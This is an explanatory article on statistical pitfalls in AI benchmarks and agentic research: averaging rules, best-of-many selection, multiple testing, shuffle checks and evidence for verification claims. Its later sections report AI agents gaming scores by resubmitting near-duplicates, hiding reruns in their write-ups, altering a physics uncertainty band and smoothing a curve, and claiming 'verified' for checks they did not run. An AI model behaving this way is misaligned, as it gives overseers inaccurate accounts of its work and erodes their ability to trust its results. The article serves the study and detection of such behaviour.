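| B | 88% (792 correct) | 45% (45 correct) | 837 / 1,000 = 83.7% | (88 + 45) / 2 = 66.5% |

If easy items have a total weight of w, A's lead in percentage points is 2w − 15(1 − w), or 17w − 15, so A leads only when w is above 88.2%. Easy items make up 90% of the benchmark, just above this threshold. With 870 easy and 130 hard items, B would lead under both rules.

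Item weighting, also called micro-averaging, makes sense if the mix of items resembles the work the model will do. Group weighting, or macro-averaging, makes sense if each group represents a separate ability and the group sizes reflect only how easy the items were to collect. With group weighting, though, a few items in a small group can change the result a lot.

The two rules often give similar rankings in published benchmarks. *GENEB* (2026), which tests 40 models of genetic data on 100 tasks, reports a correlation of 0.988 between the two rankings. In *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the taste of foods, the same model ranks first under both rules, but the rank correlation across all 12 models is only 0.881.

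The percentages can differ much more. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticize some of the agents' papers and checked how many of the criticisms their grading criteria covered. For 73 criticisms about scientific quality, coverage was 89% when they averaged each paper's percentage, but 75% when they pooled the criticisms. The criteria missed most on the papers that attracted the most criticism, and averaging by paper gives those papers less weight than pooling does.

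A table can also mix the two rules. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find and organize research papers, weights one column by paper and the next by survey. To confirm which definition had produced the first column, the benchmark's creators recomputed that column in six ways. One matched to within 0.002 percentage points on average, while weighting by survey was off by about 1.1 points. A note under the table stating the rule for each column would save other researchers this work.

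### Means, medians and best attempts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, tested how much coding agents can speed up 32 scientific programs. An agent's score is the average share of running time it saves. For an earlier version of the benchmark they ran eight agents three times on each task, which allows the scores of three of them to be combined in different ways:

| Agent | Mean of all three rounds | Median run on each task, then mean over tasks | Mean over tasks in each round, then median round |
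|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.7 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.3 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.8 | 19.9 | 19.3 |

Flash comes first under two of these rules and last under the other. The last two columns both use a median and differ only in whether the script takes it before or after averaging over tasks. These agents' scores varied between rounds with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.1 points, so the data do not establish any of the three orders.

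A script may also keep only each agent's best attempt. An agent that scores 50% three times has a higher average than one that scores 30%, 40% and 70%, but a lower best score.

### Averaging ratios

Many benchmarks report speedups, which are ratios of an old running time to a new one. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gives the example of one program that runs at half its former speed and another at twice its former speed. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2.0 is 1.25, an apparent improvement of 25%. But swapping the old and new versions changes the ratios to 2.0 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so each version appears 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2.0), is 1.0 in both directions.

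But the geometric mean does not measure total running time. If the first program went from 100 seconds to 200 and the second from 10 seconds to 5, the total rose from 110 seconds to 205. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, advises researchers to decide first which quantity matters and whether they care about relative or absolute changes in it. The geometric mean is right for relative changes. For total time, a researcher can add up the seconds or use a weighted harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the weighted average of the reciprocals. In Nematallah's data on more than 9,000 computers, one machine has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than another, but the other machine's harmonic mean is 19% higher. Nematallah also found that most work presented at a 2023 computer architecture conference did not state which average it used.

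The harmonic mean gives low values more influence than the geometric mean does. *GSO* (2025), another benchmark of software optimization, adopted it because speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10 even though one test became ten times slower. Their harmonic mean is 0.2. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean to penalize uneven results. It gives 50.6 for scores of 90, 90 and 30, but its own formula, 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30), gives 54.0.

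In the current version of Accelerate Bench, the choice of average determines which agent comes first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of running time on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus 5.5 had the higher geometric mean speedup, 3.94 to 3.83. A 10-fold speedup saves 90% of a program's running time and a 100-fold speedup saves 99%, so very large speedups add little to the average time saved but a lot to the geometric mean. Opus 5.5 also scored zero on three tasks because its provider's safety system stopped the runs. Without those tasks, it saved 65.6%.

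### Scores that depend on the other models

Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 79 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 60 | 55 |

If the table contains only A and B, A wins two of the three tasks and leads 67% to 33%. When C and D are added, A stays at 67% but B rises to 78% and takes the lead, even though neither model's answers have changed. B beats C and D on every task, while A loses to both on the third task.

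According to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, HELM Capabilities, a widely used set of evaluations, used mean scores in 2025 partly for this reason. But they also found that win rates were harder to rig on a set of 24 reasoning tasks. A typical developer trying to reach first place by training on the test questions would need to cheat on 22 tasks under mean win rate but only 13 under mean score, assuming that such training raises the score on a task to 100%.

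Comparing models in pairs by the number of tasks each wins keeps other models from affecting the result. But A can then beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) accepts this drawback in an otherwise attractive rule.

### Recomputing the table

When several rules are defensible, a researcher can apply all of them and report which conclusions hold. For a table with one row per agent, paper and criterion, this takes a few lines:

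```python
share = grades.groupby(["agent", "paper"])["passed"].mean()
rules = pd.DataFrame({
    "average share": share.groupby(level="agent").mean(),
    "pooled":        grades.groupby("agent")["passed"].mean(),
    "at least 90%":  (share >= 0.9).groupby(level="agent").mean(),
    "clean":         (share == 1).groupby(level="agent").mean(),
})
print(rules, rules.rank(ascending=False))
```

*FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the mean of nine measures. It also recalculates the ranking by leaving out each measure in turn, by giving equal weight to the measures that a program calculates and those that a language model judges, and by replacing the mean with the median. Using the median changed the order of only one of the 78 pairs of models. With the median, one model's score would stay at 0.828 even if its pass rate fell from 53% to zero. The paper describes this as an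 advantage of the median, but a user who needs finished tasks would see it as a defect.

The two ranking rules have to differ in substance. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that average rank and mean win rate always put models in the same order, so agreement between them adds no evidence. A ranking can also stay the same by luck. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing expert raters with a crowd left the order of six models unchanged, but the study estimates that shifts of the same size have a 28% chance of changing at least one model's place among 6 models and an 86% chance among 10.

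Researchers call a systematic version of this exercise a multiverse analysis, because it follows many defensible paths through the same data. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI makes it easy to generate many such analyses and pick the one with the desired result. The researcher should therefore choose the rules before seeing the rankings and publish the result of each one. For the integrity table, that could look like this:

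| Conclusion | Average share | At least 90% | Clean papers | Holds under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra ranks first | 97.8% to 90.4% | 13 to 9 | 11 to 6 | Yes |
| Astra, Opus 5.5 and Sol rank above the other six | 88.7% to 66.5% | 9 to 0 | 4 to 0 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 ranks above Sol | 90.4% to 88.7% | 9 to 9 | 4 to 6 | No |
| Fable 5 ranks fourth | 66.5% to 65.3% | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | No, it ties with five others under two rules |

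## Reporting the best of many runs

In 2026 a team of alignment researchers gave a group of Claude agents the shared task of teaching a language model some invented concepts without making it less coherent. The agents submitted results for about 16 hours. A program scored every submission on held-out data, which the agents were not supposed to optimize against directly, and posted the score on a leaderboard. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicate configurations in a row, each another chance at a lucky score. The chart of best scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team found the near-duplicates when it paused to ask copies of the agents what they were working on.

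In another of the team's runs, the agents had to improve a blog post that language models graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the grades varied by chance and kept resubmitting the same text.

A chart of the best score so far can rise even when nothing improves, because it never falls. If all submissions are equally good, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Over 150 submissions, the expected number of new records after the first score is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150, or about 4.6. Most of them come early, so the chart shows rapid gains that gradually slow down, much as it would if the agents were making real progress.

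### How much luck adds

In the invented evaluation of 30 questions, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points around a true average of 50%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs is

expected best = μ + c × σ, where c = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here μ is the true average score and σ is the standard deviation between runs. The function φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. For ten runs, c is 1.54, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 5.5, or about 58%. The best run in the invented log scored 60%.

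| Runs | c | Expected best, 30 questions per run | Expected best, 300 questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 55% | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% | 53% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 62% | 54% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 65% | 55% |

The first few runs raise the expected best score the most. A researcher who runs an unchanged method ten times has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one score above 55%, which could be mistaken for a five-point improvement over 50%. Longer tests reduce the problem because scores vary less from run to run.

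Selection also exaggerates real differences. Suppose a researcher runs ten configurations once each. Their true averages vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise with a standard deviation of 5.5 points affects each score. On average, the best score will be about 59%, but the configuration that produced it will have a true average of only 51%. Real differences make up 2² / (2² + 5.5²), or 12%, of the variance in the scores, so on average only 12% of the winner's nine-point lead over the 50% mean is real.

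The share can be larger in practice. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Akata (2026) varied the instructions, time limit, model and other settings of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variance in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same configuration. If the other 46% reflected only real differences between configurations, a configuration that led after one run would keep, on average, a little under half of its lead in a second run.

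### Tuning and undisclosed selection

Trying many configurations and keeping the best, called tuning, is a normal part of machine learning. Researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose among configurations, and measure the chosen configuration once on the third (the test set). Luck can still affect the test score, but choosing the best configuration doesn't bias it upward, however many the researchers tried.

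In the run with the invented concepts, the leaderboard showed the held-out score after every submission. The agents could therefore use the held-out data to choose what to submit next, which made it a validation set. An unbiased final score would have required data that had never affected the leaderboard.

A researcher whose best run out of ten scores 58% should rerun that configuration with new seeds. If its true average is 50%, ten new runs will average about 50%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The reruns should also use new questions, because a configuration can suit the original 30 questions better than others of the same kind. The researcher could then write: "We tried ten configurations once each, chose the one with the highest validation score (58%), and ran it ten more times on 300 new questions, where it averaged 51%." The number of attempts should include the runs of every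 agent that worked on the problem, even those that crashed or were abandoned.

The random seed's role also matters. If the seed affects only how a finished model picks its words, a lucky run's good result won't carry over to later use. If it affects training, each run produces a different model, and one of them may really be better. A company can reasonably release the best of ten trained models after testing it on new data, but it can't conclude that the training method is better, because the next model trained the same way will probably be closer to the average of the ten.

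Reporting the best of several runs biases the score upward even when the paper discloses it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, ran each configuration only three times because of the cost, and it states that it reports the best score among the runs with a valid submission. If three runs differ only by chance, the best is expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Readers can allow for that only if they know the spread between runs. Leaving out invalid submissions also hides how often an agent fails.

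### Selection by two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether automated research systems select results in this way. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that use language models to plan experiments, run them and write papers. The researchers invented a task to make sure the models had not seen it in training. A program must work out a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes, such as "exactly three triangles", and decide whether new sequences satisfy it.

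The researchers looked for four problems, each with its own experiment:

| Problem | How they isolated it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | They offered 20 datasets of known difficulty under random names and in random order, with earlier best scores | Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs that made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favored easy datasets |
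| Training on test data | They gave 20% or 30% of the test items wrong labels, so scores well above 80% or 70% would be suspicious | Neither system did so, but both sometimes replaced or shortened the dataset without saying so in the paper |
| Reporting only the more flattering metric | They defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and placed wrong labels so as to lower one of them | No evidence of this, but the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported |
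| Selecting results by test score | They reversed the test scores of finished experiments and left the other scores unchanged | Both systems changed their selections |

The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets when it saw the earlier scores, choosing the easiest of five levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it did not see them. It also changed the data without saying so, which had large effects. In three of 20 runs, it reported 100% accuracy on a test where the wrong labels should have kept the score near 80% or 70%.

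For the selection experiment, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five experiments from each. In the original version, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment that had looked best in training now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same selections in both versions. The researchers ran the selection step ten times per project and version:

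| Rank by training and validation score | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never selected the worst experiment in the original version, but selected it about half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It still selected the experiment with the best validation score most often, and some of the change could be a sensible response to an experiment that did well in training and badly on new data. Even so, a program that decides which result to report should not see the test scores.

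The study's significance tests treat the 200 selections per version as independent, although they were ten repeats on each of 20 projects. In the extreme case where all repeats on a project agree, the result for The AI Scientist v2 amounts to about 10 projects out of 20 compared with none, a difference that chance would rarely produce. For Agent Laboratory, the fall from 78.5% to 43.5% would amount to about 16 projects compared with 9, which is borderline significant.

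Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four problems as a reviewer. For each problem, it judged 200 cases, half of which had the problem. Where a problem was rare or absent in the systems' own work, the researchers inserted it by hand.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four problems | 51.4% | 74.0% |
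| Correct verdicts, selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Cases of such selection detected | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms about such selection | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did little better than chance. A paper normally describes only the selected experiment, while the logs also contain the others. The study reports p-values below 10⁻⁷ for the improvement on each problem, but these don't match its own percentages. For selection by test score, applying the same test to 107 and 140 correct verdicts out of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.001. The improvement is still well supported.

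A false-alarm rate of 27% would be a burden in practice. If 100 of 1,000 papers had selected results by test score, the reviewer would correctly flag 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. The flags could still help a person decide which logs to read first.

### Reruns missing from the write-up

Luo and colleagues studied systems built on models from 2025 or earlier. More recent models have done the same thing while describing it plainly in their working notes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an agent can discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that its model has never seen. That technique is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5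 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

Neither agent made much progress, and both began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Their transcripts show that they understood this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

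Epoch AI excluded the gains from these reruns as outside the scope of the task. Fable 5's technique then showed no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Epoch AI counted just the part within the task's scope and compared the methods after similar training times. Sol's method also made training much slower, so the drop from 35% to 15% doesn't measure the contribution of the reruns alone. Sol seems to have obtained the remaining gain by copying earlier methods it had access to.

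InnovationEval has so far used only one target paper, and agents do better on some other tests. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents tried to beat published methods in ten research environments. They succeeded in 84% of attempts when asked to improve the method and in 74% when asked to innovate.

Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many tries went into each attempt. If an agent runs an unchanged method ten times and compares its best score with a single run of the original, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the agent will appear to win 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. *Scientist World* guards against this by also scoring each attempt on held-out data. But it averages that score with the score on visible data, so a lucky result on the visible data can still raise the total. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether the gains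 carried over to the held-out data.

### Patterns in random numbers

Selection can also happen within a single analysis, when an agent runs many statistical tests and reports the most striking result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 simulated people, with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behavior. All the values were random noise. When he asked whether the data contained any interesting patterns, Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. It also suggested why the trend turned up slightly for people with postgraduate degrees.

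Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons it had made. Claude replied that it had run about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value was 0.019 × 25 = 0.475, and Claude withdrew the finding. With 25 independent tests on pure noise, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%.

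A new session with the same data reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). It also reported two patterns in screen time and explained why each finding mattered. The difference between women and men would still be significant after correcting for 25 tests, because 0.0001 × 25 is only 0.0025. The first session said it had covered all pairwise correlations and group comparisons, yet it called the education result the strongest. At least one session must therefore have missed a comparison, calculated it differently or reported it wrongly. The count of 25 is also doubtful, since 11 variables form 55 pairs. A script that records every test as it runs gives a more reliable count than asking the agent afterwards.

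### Shuffling the data on purpose

Real data rarely come with a known answer, but a researcher can create one by destroying the relationships in a copy. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, shuffle each column of a table separately. Each column keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer come from the same person, so any relationship an agent finds is due to chance.

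The agent answers a yes-or-no question about the data on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It does this 100 times with the real table and 100 times with shuffled ones. The researchers also make small changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, replacing column names with generic labels, or stating in the question that the answer is probably yes. They then apply two checks:

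- The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. It redraws the 100 answers 10,000 times and counts how often the average is 50 or lower.
- The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data. It calculates OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx, the area shared by the two distribution curves. A value near 0 means the agent responds differently to real data and noise, and a value near 1 means it responds the same way. The researchers require a value below 0.2.

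They applied the checks to GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on 11 published datasets. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on California schools, shows why both checks are useful. It passed the Yes check with an average answer of 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a mortgage dataset that passed both. But it failed the overlap check because its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent's "yes" about the schools was harder to distinguish from its answers to noise.

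Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a positive answer was poorly supported for six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was no, so averaging repeated runs would have avoided a false yes. A single run was riskier because the agent answered yes at least once for every dataset. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more.

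When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking a second agent how reliable the result was didn't help much. Its estimates of how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive answer had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequency on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

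An agent can pass both checks and still reach the wrong conclusion. The 100 runs all use the same dataset, so a small p-value in the Yes check shows that the agent answers consistently, not that the data contain strong evidence. Shuffling also removes misleading relationships, not just real ones. Suppose people who own more books live longer only because they are richer. An agent that ignores income will find the relationship in the real data but not in the shuffled data, so it will pass both checks while falsely claiming that owning books makes people live longer.

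The same idea works for choosing among configurations. Suppose a researcher has run ten configurations three times each and the best one averages 55%. Shuffling the configuration names across the 30 runs shows what the best average would be if the configurations made no difference:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
best = []
for _ in range(1000):
    names = rng.permutation(runs["config"])
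    best.append(runs["score"].groupby(names).mean().max())
print(np.mean(best))
```

With a true average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs, the result is about 50 + 1.54 × 5.5/√3, or 55%, so the apparent five-point gain is no larger than chance would produce. This test needs at least two runs of each configuration, because with only one run each, shuffling the names leaves the highest score unchanged. It also needs the complete log, because an agent that deletes its weaker runs removes evidence of how much the scores vary.

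## A physics plot with an altered uncertainty band

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, altered a plot until it looked right. This goes further than reporting only the luckiest run, because in that case a run did produce the reported score. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, was supervising the agent through a particle physics calculation, which he described in an essay that Anthropic published in March 2026.

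Schwartz gave Claude Code only written instructions and never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations. He chose the kind of problem he gives to second-year graduate students and was confident he could solve it himself, so he could check every step. After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The finished paper came out in early January, after 110 versions and about two weeks of work. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI.

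### What the curve and its band show

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of that spray with a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the particles fly off in two opposite directions and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. The plotted curve shows how often each value should occur according to theory.

Physicists calculate the curve in steps, first for three outgoing particles and then for four or more. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly apart at angles of 120 degrees. The curve from the first step therefore drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next step adds a correction above that point. Its main terms, relative to the height of the first curve just below 3/4, are

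(α/2π) × (5.67 ln²c + 7.83 ln c), where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4)

Here α, about 0.118, is the strength of the strong nuclear force. At C = 0.76 these terms are 86% of that height, but at C = 0.7501 they are six times as large as the curve they are supposed to correct. A technique called resummation adds up the largest terms from all later steps and replaces this spike with a gentle slope called a shoulder.

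The band around the curve shows how much the uncalculated terms might change the curve. Physicists have to choose reference energies, called scales, for such a calculation. An exact answer would not depend on the scales, but an approximate one does, so physicists vary them and record how far the curve moves. This calculation has a hard scale for the original collision, a jet scale for the narrow sprays of particles that emerge from it, and a soft scale for low-energy particles. Unlike a confidence interval, the band has no stated probability of containing the true value.

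The final paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), uses five values of the hard scale, from half to double its central value. Three other settings control the jet and soft scales and take 3, 3 and 11 values. That gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 11 = 495 combinations, and the band runs from the lowest resulting curve to the highest. Between C = 0.75 and 0.85, the band extends about 15% to 20% to either side.

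### How Claude altered the results

When Schwartz read the first draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters until its plots agreed, instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreement. He questioned one suspicious term, and Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. Claude could correct most of the mistakes once he pointed them out, and after a few more days it reported that it could find no others.

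Claude then drew the curve with its uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for the hard, jet and soft variations, but Claude left out the hard ones because they seemed too large. As an invented example, suppose that varying the hard, jet and soft scales one at a time moves the curve by up to 15%, 8% and 5%, respectively. A band that covers all these curves extends 15% to each side, but without the hard variations it extends only 8%. The central curve stays the same, so comparing it with another calculation would not reveal the omission.

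Claude also decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and adjusted its shape. But a correct curve doesn't have to be smooth. The one in the final paper has a small jump at C = 3/4, because the second-step terms on the two sides don't quite match. Schwartz notes that the jump lies well within the uncertainty band and expects a more precise calculation to reduce it. Smoothing out such a jump would hide evidence that the approximation is incomplete there.

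### Why the correct plot looks almost the same

Schwartz describes the final plot as similar to the altered one. Much of the curve doesn't depend on the new work, because the final paper uses the ordinary two-step calculation below 3/4 and gradually switches off the resummation well above 3/4. An error in the resummation would therefore show mainly in a narrow strip just above 3/4.

Within that strip, a physicist expects a gentle slope and a band about as wide as those in related calculations. Claude had altered its plot to fit these expectations, and the correct result happened to fit them too. A good-looking plot was therefore not evidence that the calculation was right. If the correct result had been surprising, the same alterations could have hidden a discovery.

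### An error in the central formula

A more serious mistake, in the paper's central formula, affected everything that followed. The formula combines separate factors for the original collision, the jets and the soft particles. The December 22 draft of *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (2025) took the jet factors unchanged from earlier work on two other measures of a spray's shape. Schwartz had co-written that work, but he did not spot the error at first because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm where the problem was. Claude then derived the correct jet factors after a short instruction to start from first principles.

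The two versions disagree about what happens when a jet widens. If m is the mass of the jet and Q the total energy, C rises by m²/Q² times the following number:

| Direction in which the jet widens | December draft | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Within the plane of the three jets | 2.67 | 0 |
| At right angles to the plane | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Average over all directions | 2.67 | 2.25 |

A limiting case is enough to show that the draft is wrong. The definition of the C-parameter is

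C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

where the three λ's measure how the particles' momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions and add up to 1. If all particles lie in one plane, λ₃ is zero and C equals 3λ₁λ₂, which is at most 3 × ½ × ½ = 3/4. A jet that widens within the plane therefore cannot push C above 3/4, but in the draft's formula it does.

### The checks that worked, and their limits

Claude did not know which checks to make, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones for the field. Each check revealed errors in the equations or the code. A student who had to learn the method might have spent two weeks on each one, while Claude took about five minutes.

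One check uses the fact that the exact result can't depend on the reference energies. The rates at which the factors change with those energies must therefore balance, and in the final paper they do:

hard = jets + soft

−6C_F − β₀ − 2K ln 3 = (−6C_F − β₀ − 4K ln 3) + 2K ln 3

C_F and β₀ are constants of the theory, and K is a combination of such constants equal to 17/3. A balanced equation is good evidence only if the three rates were calculated separately, because someone who knows two of them can choose the third to make it balance.

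Another check is to switch the resummation off, which should reproduce the terms already known from a 1997 calculation by Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber. The curve in the final paper does approach these terms, but a wrong formula can also pass this check. In code for a more precise version, Claude multiplied the known terms by a suppression factor, so setting the factor to 1 returned the known terms even though the formula was wrong. The December draft also gave the known terms correctly despite its faulty jet factors. In the correct calculation, the ln 3 contributions from the jets and the soft particles cancel in these terms, so comparison with the 1997 result can't detect whether both contributions are missing.

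Rederiving a quantity from scratch exposed errors that such comparisons missed. Claude had asserted, without a derivation, that a soft particle raises C in proportion to the particle's energy, whatever its direction. When Schwartz had Claude start again, it found that the increase also depends on the square of the particle's motion out of the plane.

Line-by-line review found further errors, but the final paper, dated January 7, 2026, still has an inconsistent step. One line gives a quantity R as 1 + (α/4π)(−4K ln²c + …), and the curve's height is proportional to 1 − R. The leading term of 1 − R should then be (α/2π) × 2K ln²c, but the paper continues with the established value, (α/2π) × K ln²c, so the leading term in the earlier line is too large by a factor of two. The error probably didn't affect the plot, because Schwartz computes the curve from a different formula that passes the test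 with the resummation switched off.

Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but in a few cases they had all missed the same terms. For instance, none could correctly apply MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinite quantities, or account for a leftover log(4π).

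### When a model reports that it has verified something

Schwartz found that Claude "says 'verified' when it hasn't actually checked." The December draft, for example, reports that a direct calculation of the soft rate gave 12C_F + 2β₀, and describes the agreement with the balance condition as a nontrivial check. The final paper has 2K ln 3 instead.

The draft's equations give reason to doubt that the calculation produced this value. The constant β₀ depends on the number of quark types, but the integral describes a single extra gluon and does not include that number. The value follows directly from the draft's version of the balance condition, so satisfying that condition was not independent support for the value. Claude later conceded a similar point when Schwartz challenged one of its "verification" documents, which had described coefficients as "constructed to satisfy" the condition.

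Elsewhere the draft reports a numerical check, accurate to 0.1%, of the formula for soft particles. That formula was correct and stayed in the final paper. A reader who saw only the two claims of verification could not have told which one to believe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes similar behavior in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often reported unfinished work as complete and played down problems. In one case he asked Claude to convert a program to a new way of running its tasks. Claude added new functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. When Greenblatt asked whether the program now worked as requested, Claude said it did not.

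Having a second model review the work helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them which kind of cheating to look for. His account rests mainly on his own experience with unusually difficult tasks, many of them hard to check, so it can't establish how common the behavior is in ordinary use. He gave a 70% chance that the behavior would become much rarer within a year.

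Researchers measured the behavior more systematically later in 2026, in 8,600 coding sessions. They counted a session as overselling if the agent's statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supported. They classed a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions.

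If sessions were independent, someone who used an agent 50 times would have a 60% chance of at least one severe case. But problems can cluster. In the same study, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of another behavior, in which agents weakened or bypassed checks on their work. An average over sessions may therefore be a poor guide to a particular user's risk.

The public part of the sample came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. These developers are early adopters and may not resemble other users. The rest came from the researchers' own work. Different models handled different tasks, so the data can't show which model oversells least. The judge saw only the transcript and was told to leave doubtful cases out of the severe category, so 1.8% may be too low. The sessions involved general programming,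 and the rate for data analysis or physics could be quite different.

### Evidence that should come with the claim

A claim of verification should come with enough material for someone else to repeat the check. For the band in Schwartz's paper, the record could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Object of the check | The band between C = 0.75 and 0.85, with the version of the script that computed it |
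| Expected result and its source | 495 combinations, from a plan written before the run |
| Actual result | The number of combinations and the lowest and highest curves, in a file saved by the script |
| Exclusions | Every rejected combination and the reason |
| Evidence that the check can fail | After someone removes the hard scale on purpose, the script stops |
| Outside the check | Whether the central formula is correct |

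The script can test the number of combinations automatically:

```python
sources = ["hard_scale", "t_min", "transition", "width"]
settings = curves[sources].drop_duplicates()
assert len(settings) == 5 * 3 * 11 * 3     # 495 combinations
```

If the hard scale stays fixed, only 99 combinations remain and the script stops. The test should run before the script rejects any combinations. Schwartz draws the final band from all "valid" combinations but doesn't define "valid", so a reader would need the list of exclusions to check that the script hadn't discarded curves for moving too far.

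The saved output should come directly from the program, because a model can invent a results table as easily as it can write "verified" without checking. For a derivation on paper, the equivalent is a calculation with every step written out. In his standing instructions, Schwartz told Claude to show each calculation or admit that it didn't know. He found that such instructions helped only a little, and he still had to ask Claude to check again until it found nothing new.

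## Checking charts against the data they were drawn from

Schwartz had to have the physics redone before he could be sure that Claude's plot was wrong. Most charts are easier to check, because the correct numbers are already in a table and can be compared with the chart.

### Bars that did not match their labels

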